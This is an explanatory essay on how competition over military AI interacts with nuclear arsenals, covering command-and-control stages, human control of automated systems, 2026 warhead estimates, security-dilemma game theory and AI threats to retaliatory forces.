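# AI and Nuclear Arms Races: How Competition Pushes States Toward Automated Military Systems

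## What are the two arms races, and where can machines enter a nuclear arsenal?

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up weapons largely in response to each other. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All nine are modernising their arsenals, and several are enlarging them. Many of these governments are also competing over military artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that finds targets, sorts intelligence, steers drones or advises commanders. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense adopted an "AI-First" strategy that presents adopting AI as a race, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' record of a meeting of more than 60 specialists.

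States can observe a rival's nuclear arsenal more easily than its military AI. Missile silos show up in satellite photographs, and analysts can estimate how many warheads a country has partly from the plutonium and enriched uranium it has produced. Photographs can't show the software in a command post. Private companies build most advanced AI, and armed forces then adapt it. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that military advantage comes more often from working a technology into training and routine than from inventing it, so even a clear view of a rival's laboratories would reveal little about its army.

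The pressure to act quickly connects the two arms races. A state that fears a sudden attack on its nuclear forces may automate more of its detection and response, and its rivals may then feel they have to do the same.

### Deterrence and what unsettles it

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Between nuclear-armed states, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to survive a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. States protect that ability by putting missiles in submarines or on mobile launchers, hardening silos, or building more missiles. Counterforce attacks threaten it by targeting an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities.

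Suppose a state has 100 missiles, and an enemy could destroy 90 of them in a first strike and shoot down half of the rest in flight, so that five would arrive. If better tracking let the enemy destroy 98, only one would arrive. A modest gain for the attacker removes most of the retaliation, so a state with a small arsenal has reason to watch a rival's sensors and missile defences as closely as the rival's warheads.

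Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. It weakens when leaders on either side suspect they will lose any weapons they don't use soon. One response is launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before it lands. This saves the missiles from destruction, but leaders must act on an alarm that no explosion has yet confirmed. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes much less. Decision time is what remains of that flight time after the minutes needed to detect the launch, check the alarm and send out an order. In other scenarios, leaders may have days or weeks to decide, as Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

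Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects a nuclear attack and decides on, orders and carries out nuclear use. It is an accumulation of separate systems, of which the US Air Force alone owns more than 100, by Shanahan's count.

### Kinds of machine, and where the person stands

Automation means that a machine does a task that a person used to do. The machine need not be intelligent. In rule-based automation, engineers write the rules in advance, such as sounding an alarm if two independent sensors report a launch. Anyone who knows the rules can work out what the system will do, but the rules may not work in situations the engineers did not foresee.

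Machine learning software extracts patterns from examples instead of following written rules. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a program that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Missile tests and satellite launches provide plenty of recorded launches to learn from, so software trained this way can become very good at recognising missiles. But it has no examples of a nuclear missile attack, the event that matters most, because none has been recorded.

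Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text and can summarise reports, draft plans or argue for a course of action. An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can carry out a series of steps by itself. Shanahan, a US lieutenant general, judged in September 2025 that language models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens his objection about brittleness more than his objection about opacity.

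How sophisticated a system's software is and how much authority it has are separate matters. The Soviet Perimeter system, which under set conditions could enable a nuclear launch without further action by the leadership, followed a fixed algorithm and predates modern AI by decades. Authority is usually described by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system can act without authorisation, but a person can intervene to stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and no one can intervene.

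These labels describe formal authority, and they can make human control look stronger than it is. An officer with two minutes, one screen and a machine's recommendation is in the loop, but may have little basis for disagreeing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, makes agreement even more likely, and Shanahan expects time pressure and stress to strengthen this bias.

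### From sensor to launch

**Sensing.** Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, and ground radars then track the missile. The US and Russia look for confirmation from both kinds of sensor before authorising retaliation, and China appears to be building a similar system. *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) relays the US estimate that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Machines already do most of this work. AI could combine more sources of data and detect failing sensors from their unusual readings, which would be useful because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

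**Warning assessment.** Human operators then judge whether the signal is an attack by interpreting what semi-automated systems show them. A learning system could compare the heat signature with those of known missiles, or add intelligence about an enemy's readiness and submarine patrols. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote one of the papers in the Federation of American Scientists report, thinks the added risk of a false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk in the existing system. Agahi is more cautious, because software that can detect a launch may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

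Long's comparison seems strongest for the sensor data alone. Intelligence on readiness is harder to interpret, because in a crisis both sides raise their readiness, often out of fear. A system that counts readiness as evidence of attack would therefore become more likely to report one when a false alarm is most dangerous. If this stage were fully automated, a machine could declare an attack and put forces on alert before any person had confirmed it.

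**Consultation.** The leader now talks to advisers and reviews the options. A US president uses a binder called the Nuclear Decision Handbook, or "Black Book". Long imagines extending it in small steps. The same pages could appear on a tablet, which could then link to databases. Next, it could offer information that the president has not asked for but, judging by his or her questions, seems to want. Finally, it could recommend courses of action, with arguments for and against. No single step looks outrageous, and a human adviser already does the last one, but each step probably makes the arrangement riskier. All of these are forms of decision support, meaning software that sorts information, assesses a situation or proposes options for a person who decides.

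Planning software could also produce new attack options during a crisis, beyond those prepared in advance. More options are useful only if the leader has time to weigh them. One panellist at the Federation's meeting defended delay itself, arguing that slow human channels, including diplomatic ones, give both sides a chance to hold back.

**Decision.** Letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons would be the extreme case of automation. The US and Chinese governments have rejected the idea. Long thinks it could still appeal to a ruler who fears being killed in a first strike and trusts no deputy with the authority to retaliate.

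**Transmission.** In the United States, the launch order is an Emergency Action Message sent by landline or radio. An attack might destroy many of those links, and AI could find new routes through those that remained. Long rates this as one of the less risky uses because the software only delivers a decision that has already been made.

**Execution.** Crews carry out the order. If a missile failed at launch, AI could work out whether another missile could cover its target without leaving a different target uncovered. A force that recovered from failures this efficiently might need fewer weapons. But Long thinks software free to redesign an attack under way would be among the riskier uses of AI, even if it needed the same presidential authentication as a human operator.

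Much of a nuclear arsenal's daily work lies outside this sequence, such as maintaining aging warheads, restocking spare parts, updating cryptographic keys and training crews. AI can help with all of these at fairly low risk. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) assume that such support work is still the main use of AI in NC3, though secrecy makes that hard to confirm.

### The systems around the arsenal

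Even if a rule kept AI out of every stage above, AI could still affect a nuclear decision from outside the nuclear command system. Conventionally armed drones can reach bombers parked on a runway. A cyber operation can cut or corrupt the links that carry warnings and orders. Missile defences reduce the number of retaliating warheads that arrive. Shanahan argues that if AI let a state reliably track mobile launchers or submerged submarines, it could make the other side less confident in its ability to retaliate and so increase the incentive to strike first.

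AI can also affect nuclear decisions by shaping what leaders believe. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on a rival's troop movements. The summary could then go into a broader assessment and later a nuclear planning document, by which time nobody remembers that a model wrote the first draft. Shanahan wants US officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also warns of deliberate deception, such as a faked video of a leader's statement during a crisis.

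AI has already greatly sped up targeting in conventional war. In the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, US forces used it to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. Agahi treats the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against relying on such assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but if a mistaken strike hit something that a nuclear-armed state's leaders regarded as part of their deterrent, they could take it for the start of a counterforce attack.

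### The nuclear competition in 2026

In their yearly count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The usable stockpile grew by about 130 warheads in a year. Russia has around 4,400 usable warheads and the United States around 3,700, together 83 per cent of the usable stockpile.

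China's arsenal is growing fastest. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) gives about 290 warheads in 2019 and about 620 now, while *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the current total at 600. Since 2020 China has also built some 320 missile silos in three desert fields. A widely repeated projection of about 1,500 warheads by 2035 came from the Pentagon's annual reports on China and assumed that the pace of the time would continue. Korda notes that it has not appeared since the 2022 edition. The Pentagon still forecasts more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Dividing the published figures by the years involved gives a rough idea of how fast the arsenal would have to grow to reach each total.

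| Period | Warheads | Average growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to January 2026 | 290 to 620 | about 47 |
| January 2025 to January 2026 | 600 to 620 | about 20 |
| Needed for 1,000 by 2030 | 620 to 1,000 | 76 to 95 |
| Needed for 1,500 by 2035 | 620 to 1,500 | 88 to 98 |

So both projections require China to build much faster than it recently has. They could still be right, because the yearly estimates are rough and the silos give China somewhere to put new missiles. Korda thinks further expansion will probably require new plutonium from two reactors at Xiapu, while Zhang considers nuclear material a weaker constraint than people often assume. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has today.

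Whether this is an arms race depends on why China is building. In a November 2025 white paper, Beijing denied ever having joined one. Some US officials think China wants parity, or a force that could coerce its neighbours. Zhang, drawing on Chinese-language sources, argues that Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011, and feared that US counterforce weapons and missile defences could leave them unable to strike back. If he is right, the buildup is a response to US weapons and so part of an arms race, despite Beijing's denial. The United States is also responding to China. Perry World House lists US concern about China's growth among the main obstacles to extending the last treaty that limited US and Russian arsenals.

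That treaty was New START, signed in 2010, which capped each side's deployed strategic (long-range) warheads. It expired in early February 2026 with no successor, leaving these weapons without a limit for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Russia had offered to keep the old limits, that the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two governments were not talking. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

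Now that the treaty has ended, there is also no official count to check estimates of Russia's deployed strategic warheads against. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549, a figure that the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* still lists. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) now estimates about 1,796. The gap does not prove a buildup, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

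The Non-Proliferation Treaty is under strain too. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognises commit to working towards disarmament. Members review the treaty every five years. By the time they met in 2026, President Trump had announced Golden Dome, a large expansion of US missile defences, and President Macron had said that France would enlarge its arsenal. Perry World House reports that the chair cut the draft text back to the treaty's most basic principles in search of agreement, but the conference still ended in May without consensus.

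## Why would states that want only to be safe end up racing?

If Zhang is right about why China is building, its buildup and the US response fit what political scientists call the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to make itself safer, it makes another state less safe, and the other responds in kind. The two governments can end up in an arms race even if neither wants war or territory.

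The idea of the security dilemma dates from 1950, when the historian Herbert Butterfield argued in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* that states that both wanted peace could go to war through misunderstanding, because fear hid each side's intentions from the other. The political scientist John Herz coined the term the same year. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) quotes his view that states without a common protector are "driven to acquire more and more power" to escape the power of others, which makes the others less secure. Herz did not develop the idea much further, but *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) did, by asking why states in this position sometimes cooperate anyway.

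### The premises

No authority stands above states to protect them or make other states keep their promises, so a threatened state can't call for help the way a householder can call the police. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a ruler rather than chaos.

Leaders also can't be sure what other states intend. Even a government that is content today, and honestly says so, can't bind its successors.

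Many of the things that protect a state also threaten its neighbours. Jervis contrasts this with putting bars on one's windows, which alarms only burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. British leaders saw the German fleet as aimed at them, and Jervis thinks they were right, but they often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany.

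The last premise is that misplaced trust can do far more harm than misplaced suspicion. A state that arms needlessly wastes money and strains its foreign relations, while one that trusts the wrong neighbour may lose its independence. Jervis thinks this fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else.

Two peaceful states could start arming on these grounds alone, and they are more likely to if each thinks its own peacefulness is obvious. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally suggested to Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty, and Acheson agreed. Anyone who believes this will take a rival's objection as proof of bad intentions.

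Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, points out a gap in the argument so far. If one state arms and its rival catches up, the first state loses what it gained, but that only puts it back where it started and doesn't explain why it would end up worse off. One reason is that it has wasted money. Another is that the new weapons can make both sides more vulnerable. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, so that one missile could threaten several of the enemy's. American land-based missiles became more vulnerable as a result, and Glaser judges that both countries would have been safer if neither had done it. The third reason is that arming changes what each side believes about the other.

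### A choice between holding back and automating

A 1903 British army memorandum discussed whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built one, and Russia would gain an offensive advantage if only Russia did. If both built railways, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted. The memorandum favoured building and, as Jervis notes, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

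The table below includes that fourth possibility for two states deciding whether to automate part of their nuclear warning and command. The numbers, which are invented, show how good each outcome looks to leaders who want only to be safe, with higher numbers being better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival automates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **State holds back** | 4 for each | 0 for the state, 3 for the rival |
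| **State automates** | 3 for the state, 0 for the rival | 2 for each |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. Automating alone is less attractive because neither state wants anything from the other, and the new system costs money and adds a risk of error. The worst outcome for either state is to hold back while the other automates.

If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and automating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice only if 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, which means that *p* must be more than 2/3. The threshold is this high because a state that holds back gains only 1 (4 instead of 3) if the rival does the same, but loses 2 (0 instead of 2) if the rival automates. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent will automate, even though it would prefer that nobody did and thinks the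 rival will probably hold back.

Jervis calls this game the Stag Hunt, after a story of Rousseau's. If the hunters all stay at their posts, they will catch a stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will leave to chase a rabbit.

How much trust the states need depends on the payoffs. If holding back alone is worth 1 instead of 0, because the state could survive a rival's head start, then holding back is worth 3*p* + 1, and the necessary chance that the rival also holds back falls to 1/2. American officials disagreed about a similar question when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States could tolerate the Soviet Union getting ahead for a while, and supporters thought catastrophe would then be almost certain. A state can also improve this payoff for its rival. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both sides would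 benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles, since a less vulnerable rival has less reason to act on fear.

If the payoff for automating alone in the original table rises from 3 to 5, each state does better by automating, whether its rival holds back (5 against 4) or automates (2 against 0). Trusting the rival to hold back therefore no longer affects the choice. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both states automate and get 2 each, though they would have got 4 each if both had held back.

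Leaders might put the payoff there at 5 if they thought that being first would bring lasting dominance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite analysts who think espionage would soon erase any lead, which would lower the payoff again. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

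Even a Prisoner's Dilemma need not end in a race if the states face the same choice repeatedly. A state that automates while its rival holds back gains 1 in the first round (5 instead of 4). If the rival then automates for good, the first state loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). Holding back can therefore be the better choice as long as leaders value each round at least a third as much as the one before. But this works only if each state can see what the other has done.

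The payoff for mutual automation matters too. Leaders might value it at −1 if they thought it was worse than being the only state without an automated arsenal. With the other payoffs as in the table, holding back would then be best whatever the rival did. But if automating alone were worth 5, the game would become Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will not back down. Fear of accidents can therefore restrain both states, but one state may also try to exploit the other's fear.

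Making automation safer can make states more likely to automate. In a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022), reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), spending on safety can increase risk by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner. The payoffs in the table lead to a similar result. If better testing added half a point to both payoffs for automating, the chance that a rival will hold back would have to exceed 5/6, rather than 2/3, for a state to do better by holding back too. The systems would also fail less often, so total risk could rise or fall.

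A change in beliefs can start a race even if the payoffs stay the same. Suppose a state will hold back only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival wants only safety and will hold back from here on. It puts that chance at 75 per cent, and the chance that the rival is an aggressor that won't hold back at 25 per cent, so it holds back. Then the rival automates some of its radar. The first state assumes that every aggressor would do this, but only half of peaceful states. Of 80 such rivals, 60 would be peaceful and 30 of those would automate, along with all 20 aggressors. So 30 of the 50 that automate are peaceful, or 60 per cent, which is too few for the first state to hold back. It automates as well, and its rival now has the same reason to trust it less.

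Jervis called this the spiral model. It depends on a mistake about how frightened the other side is. If every peaceful state in the rival's position would also have automated, the new radar would reveal nothing about the rival's motives, and the estimate should stay at 75 per cent. In a 1997 article, Glaser criticised the common explanation that states assume the worst when they are unsure, because uncertainty alone gives them no reason to change their minds. Drawing on work by Andrew Kydd, he argued that a spiral needs only a suspicion that the other state might already feel secure, since a secure state that keeps arming must want something other than security. Glaser later gave the example of Chinese leaders who saw President Obama's transfer of more US forces to East Asia as hostile because they thought the forces already there were enough for their stated purposes.

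### What makes the dilemma mild or severe

Jervis argued that two variables do most to determine how strongly the dilemma operates.

One is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is easier. It affects arms races by changing how much a state must spend to offset its rival's spending. Suppose a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with 50 cents of defence, and the rival can restore its position by spending half of that. An initial $100 leads to responses of $50, $25 and so on, and total spending never exceeds $200. If each side must spend $1.50 to offset a dollar, the responses are $150, $225 and so on, with no natural end. The balance also affects crises, because when striking first brings a large advantage, even a peaceful state may attack to avoid being attacked.

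Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offence and defence can matter as much as the actual balance. In 1914 most European decision-makers expected a short, cheap war in which whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. At sea, everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts favoured the defender, and both navies began the war preparing to defend themselves. The same governments in the same crisis behaved differently where they held different beliefs, which is fairly good evidence for Jervis's argument.

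The other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If peaceful states can rely on defences that can't be used to invade a neighbour, such as fortresses, they can recognise each other, and they get a warning when another state starts buying offensive weapons. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat, objected that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepted that many cases are unclear but denied that all of them are.

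The two variables combine into four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Weapons look alike** | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| **Weapons can be told apart** | Aggression is possible, but it gives some warning | Safest: peaceful states have no need of offensive weapons |

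Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate, so anything that protects that ability, such as a hardened silo, counts as defensive. Anything that would let a state escape retaliation counts as offensive, even a missile shield over its own cities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this logic in 1972 when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which tightly limited such shields.

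Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, disputes the role of Jervis's variables, arguing that great powers are always in the dilemma and almost always compete because of it, whatever the state of technology. Even so, the variables could help to explain how intense that competition gets. In the formal model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage, but they do worst when the balance is somewhere in the middle, not when attack has the largest advantage. If that is right, a modest shift towards attack could be more harmful than the simple version of the theory suggests.

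### Where does AI fall?

Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. Counting missiles limited how much damage a rival had to fear, though it never revealed what a government intended. Software offers no such limit, and a state that sees no sign of automation can't tell whether its rival is holding back or hiding something. Restraint therefore builds little trust, and states lack the visibility that cooperation in the repeated game above depends on. Secrecy might also slow a race, since states can't respond to systems they have never heard of, but governments also respond to suspicions, and a public "AI-First" strategy gives them reason to be suspicious. The counting problem is limited to software, because rivals can find physical objects such as data centres, radars and drones.

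A second worry is that the same model could handle both logistics and targeting. AI is a general-purpose technology, as Hatz notes, and a language model that schedules spare parts could in principle rank targets too. To use it that way, an army would have to connect it to intelligence, train people to use it and decide who acts on its advice. Those arrangements would differ between a supply depot and a targeting cell even if the model were identical, but a rival seldom sees them because they are inside military networks. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, governments were more suspicious of a foreign railway if it had no commercial value. That clue is of little use with AI, because AI nearly always has commercial value.

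An update could also change what a system does without changing anything visible from outside. Jervis thought peaceful states could usually wait safely because offensive weapons take time to build and are hard to hide. Updates would leave them less time. Missiles already pose some of this problem, because the same silo can hold a missile with one warhead or one with several. The problem is probably less acute for nuclear command than for drones or intelligence software, because nuclear command is a patchwork of systems and changing one part is unlikely to be quick.

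Military AI therefore seems hard to sort into offensive and defensive kinds, though this is easier when an observer can see the whole system. It is much less certain whether military AI favours attack. Rendall and colleagues cite fears that AI could help attackers invent biological weapons or find submarines and mobile launchers. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods.

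In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that the balance can shift over time as investment grows, helping attackers at first and defenders later. With a few drones, an attacker can look for an unguarded gap, but once both sides have thousands, the defender may be able to cover every gap. Similarly, a tool that finds software flaws helps intruders while flaws are plentiful, but helps defenders once they can find and fix nearly all of them before intruders find them.

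The argument is plausible but offers limited comfort, because nuclear-armed states might first have to get through the dangerous early period. Some of the help to defenders would also destabilise nuclear deterrence, since AI that made missile defence work would let its owner escape retaliation. AI that helped mobile launchers hide would have the opposite effect. Whether AI favours attack or defence therefore depends on what a state uses it for, and leaders who can't tell what a rival is using it for may plan for the worse possibility.

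### States that want more than safety

The argument so far assumes that both states are peaceful, but some states arm because they want to change the status quo. In the deterrence model, the main rival to the spiral model, war comes when an aggressor thinks its opponents are weak or irresolute. Restraint then invites pressure, and building up arms can keep the peace. A policy that is right under one model can be disastrous under the other. In the 1930s British leaders, who partly blamed the First World War on avoidable misunderstandings, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis says their policy would have suited a peaceful Germany, but that it "helped destroy Europe".

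Glaser uses the word "greedy" for states that would expand even if they felt safe. A greedy state might value automating alone at 5 or more, because it could use the advantage to make demands. It will automate no matter what its rival does, so a rival that holds back gets 0. Glaser explains in a 1997 article that weakening a greedy neighbour also makes a peaceful state safer, so the peaceful state may come to value automating alone at 5 instead of 3. Some game theorists object that payoffs shouldn't depend on who the opponent is, and Glaser concedes that a model with several periods would handle this better.

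The hardest rivals to deal with are both greedy and insecure. Glaser thinks Russia may be such a rival. On this reading, its leaders already wanted Ukraine before NATO moved towards admitting it, and NATO's expansion then frightened them as well, so strong deterrence would have added to their fear and restraint would have left their ambition unchecked.

The rivalry between the United States and China fits neither model neatly. Glaser points out that the ocean between them and their survivable nuclear arsenals should make it easy for both countries to feel safe at home. Taiwan is different because the two governments disagree about the status quo there. China would see even purely defensive weapons on the island as a threat, since they could make a declaration of independence more likely. Better ways to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones would not settle that dispute.

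### Telling fear from ambition

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, thinks that outsiders can't do this reliably, because neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a sound guide to its intentions. Other scholars believe that a state can reveal its motives by changing its military posture, although *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* argues that their account of how far such reassurance can work is incomplete. Rosato is probably right that no single sign is conclusive, but several signs together could still change the odds. In the example above, a move from 60 to 70 per cent would change the decision.

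One sign of whether a rival is insecure or greedy is how it responds to restraint. According to Jervis, an insecure state will reduce its arms if others conciliate it and match states that confront it, while a greedy state will take advantage of conciliation to press for more. Dividing a large concession into small steps makes this safer to test, because being cheated on any one step does little harm. But a patient aggressor might cooperate until the stakes were higher.

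A state's choice of weapons also gives some evidence of its aims. A state worried about its ability to retaliate has good reason to automate the detection of failing sensors or the rerouting of launch orders, but less need for software that tracks a rival's submarines. Peaceful states sometimes want offensive weapons too, for example because they might have to recapture lost territory or have promised to defend an ally. The United States has made such promises, so its purchases may look more aggressive than its aims are.

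Governments often treat arms beyond what defence requires as a sign that a rival may attack. In January 1939 Neville Chamberlain was rightly suspicious when he asked why Germany wanted more weapons, since no combination of powers could successfully attack it. At the 1930 London naval conference, the United States would allow Japan only 60 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers, not 70. Japan's spokesman said the Japanese public would conclude that the Americans wanted to keep the option of attacking. Governments that reason this way can identify a real aggressor, but they can also mistake a cautious rival for one.

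Records of what leaders told each other in private would be better evidence, but they usually become available only decades later. Zhang uses Chinese-language sources to try to get closer to that kind of evidence now. Future missile construction could also help test his account. If China is building mainly to ensure it can retaliate, construction should slow once its leaders think enough missiles would survive an attack, even if the United States still has many more. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how many would be enough, and better US missile defences would raise the number, so continued growth would not prove that China wants more than the ability to retaliate. A lasting halt well below the American total would be stronger evidence for Zhang's view, but one year of slower estimated growth is too uncertain to establish that a halt has begun.

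## Could AI threaten the weapons a state relies on to retaliate?

How many missiles China needs depends on how many an attacker could find and destroy. Many specialists fear that AI will help attackers destroy so many that some states can no longer count on being able to retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways a state could lose that ability in a March 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. An attacker could destroy the weapons, disable the command system that would order their use, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever a damaged force could still launch.

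The fear predates today's AI. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that computers were already undoing the methods states use to protect their arsenals. Their summary, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, reports that a warhead fired from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017, because submarines could fix their own positions more precisely and missiles had better guidance. AI can't add much to the threat to silos, since satellites already show where they are, but it could matter far more in the search for hidden weapons.

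### How good would an attack have to be?

If a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, ten launchers survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.9^100, or about 0.003 per cent. The table shows how this changes as the attacker improves.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
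| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 99% |

An attacker that destroys 99 per cent of its targets still leaves at least one launcher intact nearly two times in three. One surviving submarine could be enough to ruin the attack, because it may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

The attacker could fire two warheads at each target. If each has a 0.9 chance of destroying it and their misses are unrelated, both should miss only once in a hundred attempts. But if the first misses because the launcher has driven away, a second aimed at the same place will miss too.

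A weakness shared by all the launchers would raise the attacker's chance of destroying every one. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the attacker has found a flaw in the launchers' radios that reveals every position, allowing it to destroy all 100. Otherwise, it has an 87.5 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. An average of ten launchers still survive, as before, so the average doesn't reflect the rise in the chance of losing all of them from 0.003 per cent to 20 per cent.

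Soviet submarines shared a weakness of this kind. From the 1960s to the 1980s they were noisier than American ones, and many had to pass through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Lieber and Press write that at times the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Adding more submarines of the same design, using the same exits, would have helped less than adding a different kind of weapon. The United States spreads its warheads across silos, submarines and bombers partly to avoid depending on weapons that share a weakness.

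### Mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and rarely stay anywhere for long. To find them, an attacker has to combine satellite and drone images with intercepted signals and knowledge of past patrols. AI can search far more of this material than human analysts can, and do so continuously. A 2023 paper from NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, said it would not be surprising if AI were already helping with the search.

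Finding a mobile launcher doesn't guarantee hitting it, because it can drive off while the weapon is on its way. At 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after ten minutes and anywhere within 30 kilometres after half an hour, which is nine times the area. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a model of this problem developed at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In the model, with a flight time of ten minutes, covering one launcher took three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones, so 100 launchers would require 300 or 500 warheads.

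AI could reduce the number of warheads needed by sending a missile the launcher's new position in flight, but the missile would need very sophisticated guidance to use it. Attacking from nearby is simpler. In the model, cruise missiles launched close to the target needed only one or two warheads, and conventional explosives might be enough from a few minutes away. An attacker would therefore want drones and missiles near the patrol areas, where the other side could see them gathering and might conclude that it was about to lose its launchers.

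The launchers' owner can also deceive the AI. Changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make recognition software misclassify it, even if the deceiver has no access to the software. A state could also drive its launchers along the same routes for years, so that a rival's software learned the pattern, then change routes in a crisis. At a RAND workshop in 2017, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists thought AI could learn to track launchers. Another group, which included an expert on networks that generate realistic fakes, disagreed because it considered this vulnerability to deception intrinsic to most machine learning. AI has advanced greatly since then, but Rendall and colleagues still list clever manipulation as a known weakness of the most advanced systems.

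Edward Geist, who wrote the RAND paper with Andrew Lohn, made the general case for the hider in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) explains one of his arguments, that more sensors don't help much if some of the data are false. An analyst needs a theory of which reports to ignore, and the only data available to test that theory are just as doubtful. Geist expects AI to be more useful for producing false data than for detecting them. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, writes that Geist's "fog-of-war machines" would combine AI-made fakes with false signals and radar deception. The hider can also rehearse against its own launchers, which it knows much better than the attacker does.

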